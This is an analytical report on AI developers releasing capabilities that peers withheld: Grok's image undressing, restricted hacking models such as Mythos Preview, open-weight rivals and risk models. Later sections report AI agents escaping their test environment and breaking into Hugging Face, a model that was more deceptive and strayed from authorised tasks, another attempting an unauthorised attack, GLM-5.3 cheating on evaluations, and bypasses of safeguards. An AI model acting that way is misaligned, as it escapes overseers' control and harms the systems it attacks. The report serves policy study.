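The altered photographs are different because xAI does not defend them. In November 2026 it called sexual content involving minors abhorrent and said that explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place on X or in Grok. Its competitors would agree, so a different view of what is harmful cannot explain why Grok made these images and ChatGPT did not. xAI either expected much less abuse than its peers did or expected the abuse and tolerated it.

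The "low risk" rating is the closest thing on record to a forecast, and if X meant it, it was a serious misjudgment. But X wrote it for a regulator and had good reason to make the risk sound small, and the report left out the tool that caused the trouble.

Other evidence suggests that nobody tried very hard to find out. According to internal documents cited by Vergnolle, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and by the end of that year Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. New Mexico alleges that the companies ignored warnings from their own staff, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). No court has tested that claim, but the Taylor Swift video was public four months before xAI opened photo editing to everyone.

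### Did competitors loosen their rules?

Several developers launched models that refused less, though mostly for text and political topics. In February 2025 OpenAI revised its published rules for ChatGPT to favour intellectual freedom and to allow more sexual and violent content in fiction. A month later it relaxed its limits on pictures of public figures. Joanne Jang, who had reported on the abuse of DALL·E 2 in 2022, said the company was moving from blanket refusals towards preventing specific harms, and that its employees should not decide what people may create. Mostaque had defended Stable Diffusion on similar grounds.

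Meta came closest to citing a competitor. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said the model refused fewer than 2% of questions on contested political and social topics, down from 7% for the previous version, and called its results comparable to Grok's. At least on politics, then, Meta treated a much smaller company's model as a standard to meet.

It is less clear whether competition led OpenAI to plan for adult content. In August 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was asked about decisions that were good for the world but bad for winning, and mentioned that the company had not put a "sexbot avatar" in ChatGPT. xAI had just launched a flirtatious animated companion. Two months later Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. He said OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of concern for users' mental health and now had better tools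 for protecting them, and he did not mention competition. OpenAI missed the December date and in March 2026 postponed the feature again.

Altman's explanation is plausible, since checking ages removes one objection to erotica. Commercial pressure probably contributed too, because he had described the same kind of product as a temptation. But OpenAI was planning written erotica for adults who asked for it, and it kept its ban on sexual images of real people without their consent. The reporters who tested Grok in January 2026 found that its main rivals had kept similar limits.

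### The five tests applied to the launches with fewer refusals

Mistral's aims were fairly close to those of its peers, but Hartford openly did not share them. Kilcher wanted to entertain. xAI shares its peers' stated aim of preventing child abuse imagery and non-consensual nudity, but its staffing suggests that this was a low priority.

Misjudging the potential harm explains little about why developers released the text models. Hartford's argument did not depend on a forecast of harm, and Kilcher may have been right that GPT-4chan hurt nobody directly. The scale of the abuse may have surprised xAI in the first days of January, but by the middle of the month the company knew what users were doing, and its product was still carrying out their requests.

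Kilcher and Hartford mainly gained attention, while Mistral won the interest of developers it hoped to sell to. xAI had more at stake. Jay Jones, Virginia's attorney general, argued that it had removed standard safeguards to push a "lagging product" to tens of millions of new users. French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites. Both are accusations by opponents in court. Still, a chatbot that started behind ChatGPT needed to give people a reason to switch, and permissiveness was the one xAI had advertised since 2023. Clearview could take legal risks because it had little to lose. xAI, whose owner was the richest man in the world, had more to lose, but its reputation for provocation may have protected it, since a scandal over a "spicy" chatbot drives away fewer customers than one over a search engine.

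Kilcher and Hartford heard the objections and rejected them. Mistral responded to criticism with a disclaimer and, a year later, a filter. xAI knew its peers' practice, because its marketing was based on departing from that practice. It tightened its rules only under pressure from governments and the press.

The text models gave people unmoderated output little sooner than they would have had it anyway, since substitutes were already available or soon would be. It is harder to tell how much sooner Grok made it possible to undress people in photos. Apps for this existed, but OpenAI, Google and Meta kept their own image tools from doing it, so a large platform might never have offered it without xAI. The net harm is easier to judge here than in the other episodes, because undressing strangers has no benefit to weigh against the harm. xAI could also have stopped it at any time, because Grok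 ran on xAI's servers.

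## Has anyone released the hacking capability that Anthropic restricted in 2026?

xAI advertised a chatbot that refused less than its competitors did. In April 2026, Anthropic did the opposite with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at breaking into software. It kept the model from the public and gave access to organisations that could use it to repair their own systems.

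OpenAI and Anthropic have since begun selling models at least as capable as Mythos Preview to the general public, with safeguards meant to block attacks. The Chinese company Z.AI has come closest to releasing the capability without effective safeguards, by publishing the weights of GLM-5.3. That model matches Mythos Preview at finding flaws in software but not at turning them into working attacks.

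### What Anthropic withheld

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. Developers have to find vulnerabilities to fix them. Exploits are mostly useful to attackers, though people who test defences need them too.

Anthropic's April 7 announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video-software code that automated tools had tested five million times. The model had also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to take complete control of a machine.

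Anthropic could describe the flaws in these programs because the developers had already fixed them. For many other flaws, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short code that would let it prove later what it had known without revealing the flaw in the meantime. This was responsible, but outsiders had to take the total largely on trust.

At launch, Anthropic gave access to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the free use ran out, participants would pay for the model, so Anthropic still planned to sell it, but only to a small group.

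Anthropic did not plan to offer Mythos Preview itself to the public, but it hoped to release models of the same class once it could block their most dangerous outputs. It expected other developers to reach the same level soon, and it restricted the model to give defenders a head start.

Outside reviewers mostly agreed that the model was a real advance. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Mythos Preview continued the trend on self-contained hacking puzzles and significantly outperformed earlier models on multi-step simulated attacks. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both beat that projection, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

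*ExploitGym* (2026) tested whether models could turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. With standard defences switched off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks within two hours and GPT-5.5 on 120, the two best results in the study. Success rates fell substantially when the defences were switched on.

In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found that Mythos was a real jump in exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Exploitation is therefore the better measure of whether anyone has released a model as capable as Mythos.

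### Later releases and who decided on them

Anthropic itself took some of the steps that followed, and the US government forced or requested others, so these were not free choices by a competitor.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Mythos Preview goes to selected organisations | Anthropic |
| April | GPT-5.5 comes out | OpenAI, a peer |
| June 9 | Claude Fable 5 goes on general sale with safeguards | Anthropic |
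| June 12 | Anthropic withdraws Fable 5 and Mythos | US government |
| Summer | GPT-5.6 starts with a limited release | OpenAI, at the government's request |
| July 1 | Anthropic's two models return | Anthropic, after the government's intervention |
| August | OpenAI pauses GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI |
| August 14 | GLM-5.3 goes to selected security partners | Z.AI, a peer |
| By mid-September | GLM-5.3's weights are public | Z.AI |
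| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra comes out | OpenAI |
| Late September | News emerges that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI |
| October 6 | Anthropic widens access for security professionals | Anthropic |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra comes out | OpenAI |

GPT-5.5 came out too soon after Anthropic's announcement to be a response to it, so OpenAI had evidently been building a comparable model at the same time. OpenAI still restricted some access, however. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) mentions a separate GPT-5.5 Cyber, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic make customers register to use their most capable models for cybersecurity work.

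Two months after restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, which used the same underlying model with added layers of safeguards. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) explains that Fable 5 passed risky requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. It also passed on requests that looked like attempts to train a rival model on its answers, but at first it didn't tell the user. Researchers objected, and Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible two days after the launch.

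On June 12, Amazon told White House officials that it knew a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The government then put Fable 5 and Mythos under export controls covering all foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because the rule was so hard to comply with. Lawfare reported in October that the models returned on July 1 and that OpenAI had initially limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Stimson Center says the government's motive may have been political, since the administration had recently clashed with Anthropic over military use of its models. Whatever the motive, we can learn little from these weeks about how much risk either company would have accepted.

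OpenAI chose to release GPT-6 Astra on September 3 with a warning about its hacking ability, roughly a month after pausing the model for triggering safety protocols, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI had paused parts of its development because its agents had escaped their intended environment and broken into Hugging Face.

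OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developer intends. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI was therefore worried about what the model might do on its own, as well as what a customer might do with it.

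By December, OpenAI had released more hacking capability than Anthropic had held back in April. AISI reported that month that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, tested with their safeguards off, had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. Ordinary customers get the models with safeguards on, and OpenAI can tighten those safeguards or withdraw the models.

### How far behind are the open models?

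Nobody can withdraw published weights, so the more serious question is when an open model will match Mythos Preview. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, measured the lag by matching each open model to the earlier closed model it most resembled. The best open model it tested was GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June.

On 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a long simulated attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Open models released in the first nine months of 2025 had been six to ten months behind. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking.

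AISI had made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably overstated the lag slightly. It warned that it could not predict from this result whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. If the lag stayed at four to seven months, an open model would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026.

In June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) had already argued that open models made the dispute over Anthropic's restriction pointless. On AISI's evidence, that was premature, because the best open model at the time matched the closed models of the previous winter, not the one Anthropic was withholding.

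Kimi K3 did not match the most capable American models either. Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, announced the model on July 16 and published its weights eleven days later. In between, British and American government evaluators tested it on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

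Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the best closed models. The network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so even that one success is weak evidence of how Kimi K3 would do against well-protected companies. In 41 tasks that tested exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choosing. The most capable models did so in about 20. But UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying.

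TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that other companies can run the published model on their own equipment. Moonshot recommends using at least 64 accelerators, which rules out most individuals but not a well-funded criminal group or a government.

In October, Epoch AI estimated that open models were six to seven months behind the leading models in hacking, with GLM-5.3 the best of the open models (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* had given a shorter average lag, four months, for AI in general in May. GLM-5.3 launched in August, so a lag of six or seven months puts it roughly level with the leading models of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

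### GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview on the same tests

Z.AI made GLM-5.3 by giving GLM-5.2 much more post-training on carrying out tasks. The two published tests that allow a direct comparison with Mythos Preview lead to different conclusions.

| Test | Mythos Preview | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known vulnerabilities | 83.1% | 84.5% |
| ExploitGym: working attacks within two hours | 157 | 105 |
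| ExploitGym: working attacks within six hours | No figure | 130 |

DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity* reports the CyberGym score for Mythos Preview, and Z.AI's own page, *GLM-5.3*, reports the scores for GLM-5.3. The difference of 1.4 percentage points on CyberGym is small enough to be chance. The difference on ExploitGym is much larger. GLM-5.3 completed fewer tasks in six hours than Mythos Preview did in two. Z.AI adjusted the time limits for each model's speed, so the comparison is rough, but Epoch AI's separate measurement also suggests that GLM-5.3 is less capable.

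GLM-5.3 therefore matches Mythos Preview at the skill where the April advance was least clear, but trails it where the advance was largest. By August, newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI were further ahead. Z.AI listed 181 successes within two hours for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 216 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic's assessment was more alarming. In April it had predicted that others would reach the level of Mythos Preview, and on September 29 it wrote that "those models have now arrived". Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards.

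Anthropic sells a competitor to GLM-5.3, so it stood to benefit from that contrast. Somebody had also already found a way past Fable 5's safeguards in June. But the broader complaint has independent support. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the previous model, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in tests by the non-profit SaferAI.

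High scores can also overstate a model's ability. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular found GLM-5.3 could carry out some multi-stage attacks but cheated on other tasks. AISI has seen cheating in all of its own hacking evaluations, so the problem is not unique to Z.AI.

A model less capable than Mythos Preview can still be dangerous. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could work backwards from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It produced working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. Closed models might well do the same, but their developers could watch for such requests and block them.

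### What Z.AI and Moonshot said about the risk

Z.AI acknowledged the danger when it announced GLM-5.3, writing that the model's abilities "create clear dual-use risks" (quoted in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*). It released the model in stages, holding back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. It also admitted that it could not control how people modified or used the model after publication, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

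Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen noticed that Z.AI's language echoed Project Glasswing's. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told them he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously cited safety as a reason for delaying the release of a model's weights.

Z.AI said it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. As with other open models, the screening and monitoring do not cover downloaded copies, and users can often remove the refusals with further training.

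The company justified publishing by arguing that defenders need open tools too. It said its models had found more than 2,400 vulnerabilities, over 1,000 of them serious, and it offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. The best example in its favour is Hugging Face's investigation of the break-in by OpenAI's agents. The guardrails on American models did not distinguish the victim from an attacker and prevented the models from helping, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead.

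But the argument does not justify so short a delay. The Stimson Center, which favours open models, points out that software developers already struggle to fix the flaws reported to them. Glasswing's members had more than four months with Mythos Preview before GLM-5.3 appeared, and found over 10,000 vulnerabilities. Two weeks with selected partners could help Z.AI test its model, but most of the world's software could not be repaired in that time.

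In October, Moonshot did limit the hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed hacking data from the training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes how the company measured the model's ability to write exploits and reduced it before publishing the weights. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) connects the change to growing fear of AI-assisted attacks.

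Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised the weights by November 4. In early December the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro the best downloadable model overall, so the company had not fallen behind by giving up some hacking ability. Moonshot gave up that ability after a domestic competitor had already made its own version available to everyone.

Users may be able to restore the missing skill through further training. AISI found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open protein models worked, but that further training might undo the effect. Nobody has yet published a similar test of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

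### Internal models that staff consider unsafe

By November, some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic wanted their companies to withhold much more than hacking capability. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said that both companies had far more powerful models than those they were selling, and that many employees no longer believed the unreleased models could be released safely. Some wanted to reserve future models for internal use, while others wanted to stop training new ones.

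The sources were anonymous, and Mills also found insiders who thought the problem was fixable. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back "even when it costs us" and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

Anthropic added that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The break-in at Hugging Face supports this, since unreleased models were responsible. In a similar incident at AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an unauthorised attack during a test. Restricting access prevents strangers from misusing a model, but does much less to stop a model from acting against its developer's wishes.

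No developer has publicly released a model that its peers were withholding because of its hacking capability. But there is clear pressure to do so. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters and critics of the race that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". At the time, OpenAI's chief scientist was warning that no laboratory could safely continue at full speed for much longer.

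### The five tests applied to GLM-5.3

Z.AI is the most plausible first mover, although it has released only part of what Anthropic withheld. It says it shares Anthropic's aim of helping defenders, and its staged release and free scans partly support that claim. But it also values open access in a way that Anthropic does not.

Z.AI knew about the model's hacking ability before it published the weights, so a mistake about that ability cannot explain the release. The company's page says the ability "developed faster than we expected", even though Axios reports that Z.AI had deliberately trained the model on hacking tasks. Z.AI may still have misjudged whether defenders would gain more than attackers, but there is not yet enough evidence to tell.

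Z.AI clearly gained from the release. According to Interconnects, good benchmark results directly affect its share price and help it raise money, and the company reportedly had annual sales of about $1 billion, much of it from installing models on customers' own computers. These customers want weights they can run themselves. Anthropic gained from its restriction too, since it could charge for access and present itself as the careful company.

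Z.AI responded to its peers' reasons more than Clearview or ElevenLabs had. It borrowed Anthropic's idea of giving defenders first access, but only for two weeks, and then took a step that Anthropic had avoided. Moonshot responded more fully by weakening its own model, though it publicly cited fear of attacks and did not say that a competitor had persuaded it.

The fifth test has no answer yet. Interconnects argued that "If not GLM-5.3, then another model" would have spread the capability. That may be right, but Kimi K3 completed only 36 ExploitGym tasks in two hours, compared with GLM-5.3's 105, and Moonshot then trimmed Kimi K3's successor. The harm from the release also depends, as Commey argues, on whether attackers or defenders had other ways to get a similar model. Shortly before GLM-5.3's launch, researchers found that open-source AI agents had been used in an attack on Taiwan's government,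 so some attackers were already using AI without it. Nobody has published a count of the attacks GLM-5.3 has since made possible or helped prevent.

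## How long does withholding last, and what does an early release change?

Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and restricted access to it. Several earlier restrictions lasted about as long. The table shows the time from when a withholding developer first publicly showed or described a capability to when anyone could first get something similar from someone else.

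| Capability | First shown by a developer that withheld it | First generally available from someone else | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face search | Google, 2011 | FindFace, 2016 | About 5 years |
| Voice cloning from a long recording | Adobe, November 2016 | Lyrebird, 2017 | About a year or less |
| Full-size GPT-2 | OpenAI, February 2019 | OpenGPT-2, August 2019 | 6 months |
| Full-size GPT-3, as a download | OpenAI, May 2020 | BLOOM, July 2022 | 26 months |
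| General-purpose chatbot | Google, May 2021 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 18 months |
| High-quality image generation | OpenAI, April 2022 | Midjourney, July 2022 | 3 months |
| Voice cloning from a short sample | Microsoft, January 2023 | ElevenLabs, January 2023 | 18 days |
| Protein structure prediction (AlphaFold 3) | Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Chai-1, September 2024 | 4 months |
| Hacking without effective safeguards | Anthropic, April 2026 | GLM-5.3, by mid-September 2026 (partial match) | About 5 months |

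Withholding lasted a median of six months. It lasted by far the longest for face search, followed by GPT-3, which few others could afford to train. ElevenLabs opened its website 18 days after Microsoft's paper on VALL-E, too soon for one company to have copied the other, so the two must have been working towards the same thing separately.

### Which dates to count

Most of these intervals would change if they were measured between different events. Google described its chatbot LaMDA in May 2021 but let outsiders register to try it only in August 2022. Counting from the later date shortens the interval before ChatGPT from 18 months to about three. OpenAI built Voice Engine in late 2022, shortly before ElevenLabs opened, but did not announce it until March 2024, so counting from the announcement puts ElevenLabs, the substitute, first.

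The date when weights appear can also be misleading, because some people who can download a model can't run it. Commey compared five releases and found that three developers published weights the day they announced the model. One was OpenAI, whose smaller gpt-oss model runs in 16 gigabytes of memory. A small hospital could probably use that model soon after its release, but probably not a model as large as Kimi K3.

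Deciding whether two products are similar enough also takes judgment. ElevenLabs needed about a minute of speech to clone a voice, while VALL-E needed three seconds. Meta had released a chatbot before ChatGPT, but hardly anyone wanted it. GLM-5.3 only partly matches Mythos Preview. A stricter standard of similarity would lengthen several of the intervals, and the last one would not yet have ended.

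### Capabilities that nobody released

A more serious problem is that the table includes only capabilities that somebody released. A capability that nobody ever releases has no interval to measure. If there were one of these for each of the nine capabilities in the table, the median for all eighteen would be at least five years instead of six months. Nobody knows how many there are, since companies rarely announce what they have decided not to build.

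Enough is public about two withheld systems to examine them. One is VASA-1, a Microsoft research project from April 2024 that turns a single photograph and a speech recording into a video of that person talking. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024) explained in *VASA-1* that the software separates a face's appearance and identity from its movements, and a second model generates new movements to fit the audio. The system can produce 40 frames a second on a desktop computer with one powerful graphics card, which is fast enough for a live call.

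Microsoft acknowledged that people could misuse the system to impersonate others, Biometric Update reported. The company said it had "no plans to release" a demonstration, a product or further technical details until it was certain that people would use the technology responsibly. The Stack dates this statement to April 15.

Microsoft has mostly kept to this. In September 2025 it introduced Copilot Portraits, animated faces that talk with users of its Copilot assistant. Tech Edition's *Microsoft gives Copilot AI human-like faces for real-time chats* reports, citing a post on Copilot's Discord server, that the feature uses VASA-1. But Microsoft withheld the ability to animate a supplied photograph, which would let users impersonate a real person. According to Microsoft's *Introducing a more immersive chat experience with Copilot Portraits*, users choose from 40 deliberately non-photorealistic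 faces, and the company limited the trial to some adults in three countries.

Microsoft's restraint did little to keep others from building similar systems. Xu and colleagues trained Microsoft's system in about ten days on one workstation with four graphics cards. Much of their data came from a public collection of videos, and a version of the motion model trained on a tenth of the clips still beat earlier systems at matching lips to speech. Seven months later, *JoyVASA* (2024) described another system that animates a portrait from audio, and the reference list of *X-Actor* (2025) includes about ten more. Although the list doesn't show how good these systems were or whether the public could use them, it does show that interest was high, so rough equivalents most likely appeared without much publicity.

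The other system generates toxic molecules. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, had software called MegaSyn that proposes new drugs and normally avoids molecules likely to be poisonous. For a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons, Fabio Urbina and colleagues made it favor toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours it produced 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and new molecules it predicted would be even more toxic.

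The researchers neither narrowed down the list nor made any of the substances, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. They left the details of their method out of the commentary they published in 2022. Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive, recalls in the slides *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that the editor and reviewers then cut more. He also wonders whether the researchers should have published at all.

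The authors withheld their method, but that can explain only a little of why no one is known to have released such a generator since. They wrote that their software resembled open-source programs that anyone could get. They also called themselves one very small company among "many hundreds" using AI to design drugs, in a passage quoted by the blogger Hasnain. Withholding the most dangerous data might not have helped much either. In *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, Campbell, Herington and White (2026) found that a model can still extrapolate to sensitive molecules after its developers remove them from the training data.

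A lack of demand is a better explanation. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, objected that the world already has enough chemical weapons without AI inventing more. When the Aum Shinrikyo cult killed people on the Tokyo subway in 1995, it used sarin, which was already decades old. Turning a design into a weapon is also difficult. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* says that the need for special equipment, regulated ingredients and practical skill still limits misuse, although AI is eroding those barriers. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, Urbina's team showed how easily someone could redirect drug-design software, but did not show that the resulting molecules were as toxic as predicted.

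A public generator of nerve agents would also have no legitimate customers, unlike face search, image generation or talking portraits, which companies can sell. The case is therefore weak evidence of whether developers would keep withholding a capability that people would pay for.

### Harm compared with what already exists

VASA-1 and MegaSyn both raise the question of how much harm one more release adds if people can already do something similar. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) calls this added harm the marginal risk. For models with published weights, it defines marginal risk as the extra risk to society compared with older technology, closed models or some other stated alternative.

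Under one framework for estimating how much risk open models add, an analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, then describes the risk and defences that would exist without open models. The analyst next looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions behind the answer. The framework's developers checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six studies were not necessarily wrong, but on their own they could not show that open models had increased the danger.

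The method gives different results for different harms. People were making fake nude images with Photoshop long before Stable Diffusion, and a bot on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women with older techniques. Kapoor and colleagues still concluded that the marginal risk was considerable, because users of open models can make and share versions adapted to one person's face. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, since attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models.

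The second verdict is from February 2024, and models such as Mythos Preview have since made it outdated. Kapoor and colleagues expected their estimates to change as models improved, and warned that this one depended on the balance between attack and defence staying roughly the same.

Staff of Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Meta helped write the paper, and they had some interest in a demanding standard of proof because their organizations publish or host open models. The standard is still sensible, because it stops critics from blaming a release for everything people do with it and stops developers from dismissing a new harm because a weaker version of that harm already existed.

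Marginal risk depends heavily on the starting point. Suppose that ten developers each release a model that raises the risk by 7% over the one before. Each can truthfully say that it added little, but together they have nearly doubled the risk. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their method for assessing marginal risk does not weigh the risk against the benefits of a release, and that it cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of.

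### Who waits longest under a restriction?

Marginal risk is usually estimated for society as a whole, but Commey breaks it down by group, because some people find a substitute for a withheld model much sooner than others. A government or a well-funded criminal group might steal the weights, train a copy on the model's answers or get access through an intermediary, while a volunteer who maintains free software can do little except wait.

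The model has three groups. Sophisticated adversaries obtain a substitute at a rate of λS per year, and defenders obtain one at a rate of λD. Opportunistic attackers, such as pranksters and small-time fraudsters, use whatever is easily available. Commey assumes that waiting times are exponentially distributed, so the chance of finding a substitute in the next month stays the same however long the search has lasted. The average wait is 1/λS years for sophisticated adversaries and 1/λD years for defenders.

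To compare the groups, Commey adds up the time that each can expect to spend with the capability while the restriction lasts, giving later years less weight. With a discount rate ρ, the total for a group with rate λ is

A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

This total rises with λ, so a restriction gives sophisticated adversaries more time with the capability than it gives defenders exactly when the adversaries find substitutes faster (λS > λD).

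In the paper's main example, λS is 0.95 and λD is 0.70, so adversaries wait about 13 months on average for a substitute and defenders about 17. After a year of restriction, 61% of the adversaries and 50% of the defenders would have one. Releasing the model at the start would have given it to everyone, so at the end of that year it would have made a difference to the 39% of adversaries and 50% of defenders who would otherwise still have had no substitute.

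Other rates reverse the result. If λS is 0.2 and λD is 1.5, a release makes a difference to 82% of the adversaries and only 22% of the defenders. The result can also reverse if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence, even when the adversaries find substitutes faster.

This is not a general case for release, mainly because a restriction that does nothing to stop a foreign intelligence service may still work well against opportunistic attackers. These attackers do not steal weights or build copies, so withholding can keep a capability from them for as long as nobody else offers it in an easy form. People like these caused much of the harm in the earlier episodes. Few of the 4chan users who made cloned celebrity voices read out abuse, or of the strangers who asked Grok to undress women in photos, could have built such a tool themselves.

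### When is a head start useful?

A developer can also give a model to selected defenders first and to everyone else later, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. The head start is useful only if the defenders finish putting protection in place before the adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a rate μ per year and the head start lasts τ years, Commey gives the probability of success as

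P = μ / (μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ))

The first part is the chance that the defenders would win the race if it had no time limit. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the public release.

If the deployment rate is 0.5 per year, the substitution rate is 4 per year and the head start is one year, defenders need two years on average and adversaries need three months. The chance that defenders finish first is 0.5/4.5, or 11.1%, and the chance that at least one side finishes within the year is 98.9%. Multiplying the two gives the head start about an 11% chance of success. Extending it would hardly help, because even a permanent head start could not raise the chance above 11.1%. If defenders also needed only three months on average, the chance would rise to 50%.

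Commey chose all of these rates to show how the formulas behave and did not estimate them from data. The same one-year head start succeeds 70% of the time with the rates in the paper's main example. The paper compares four release policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and each policy is best in some of them. Permanent restriction is best in 8% of the combinations when the assumptions vary over a narrow range and in 32% when they vary over a wide one. These percentages are not probabilities that a policy is right. No one has measured the rates that would decide a real case, such as how quickly adversaries obtain substitutes.

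In the model, adversaries and defenders find their substitutes separately, and no single event supplies both. This simplification matters particularly for first movers, because when a competitor publishes a similar AI model, everybody can download it on the same day. The first mover then ends the restriction for all the groups at once, including the opportunists who would otherwise have waited longest.

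### A game about the timing of release

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) examines the head start for hacking in more detail, modelling the decision as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a choice and the others respond. A laboratory first decides how many weeks to keep a new model from attackers while defenders use it. A defender and an attacker then compete over one or more software flaws for up to 48 weeks, each making one move a week.

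The defender must find the flaw, write a repair, test it and send it out, and users then take about nine more weeks to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from a repair the defender has already sent out. Each step has a fixed weekly chance of success that depends on the player's AI model. The paper solves the game from the last week backwards to find each side's best strategy, then works out which delay is best for the laboratory.

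A rough calculation from their figures shows why the delay matters. Each week, an attacker with Mythos Preview has a 31% chance of finding the flaw and, once it is found, a 26% chance of writing the exploit, so the two steps take about seven weeks on average. A defender using the same model needs about ten weeks to send out a repair. If the attacker has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, the two steps take nearly twelve weeks, and the defender will usually finish first.

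The main result is that the gap between attacker and defender matters more than how good the AI is. When both receive every new model at the same time, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 with GPT-4o to 0.34 with Mythos Preview on the paper's scale, while the defender ends up hardly any better off. Giving the defender Mythos Preview first lowers the frequency back to 0.27. In the simulations, giving the defender some head start was the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases, depending on the model.

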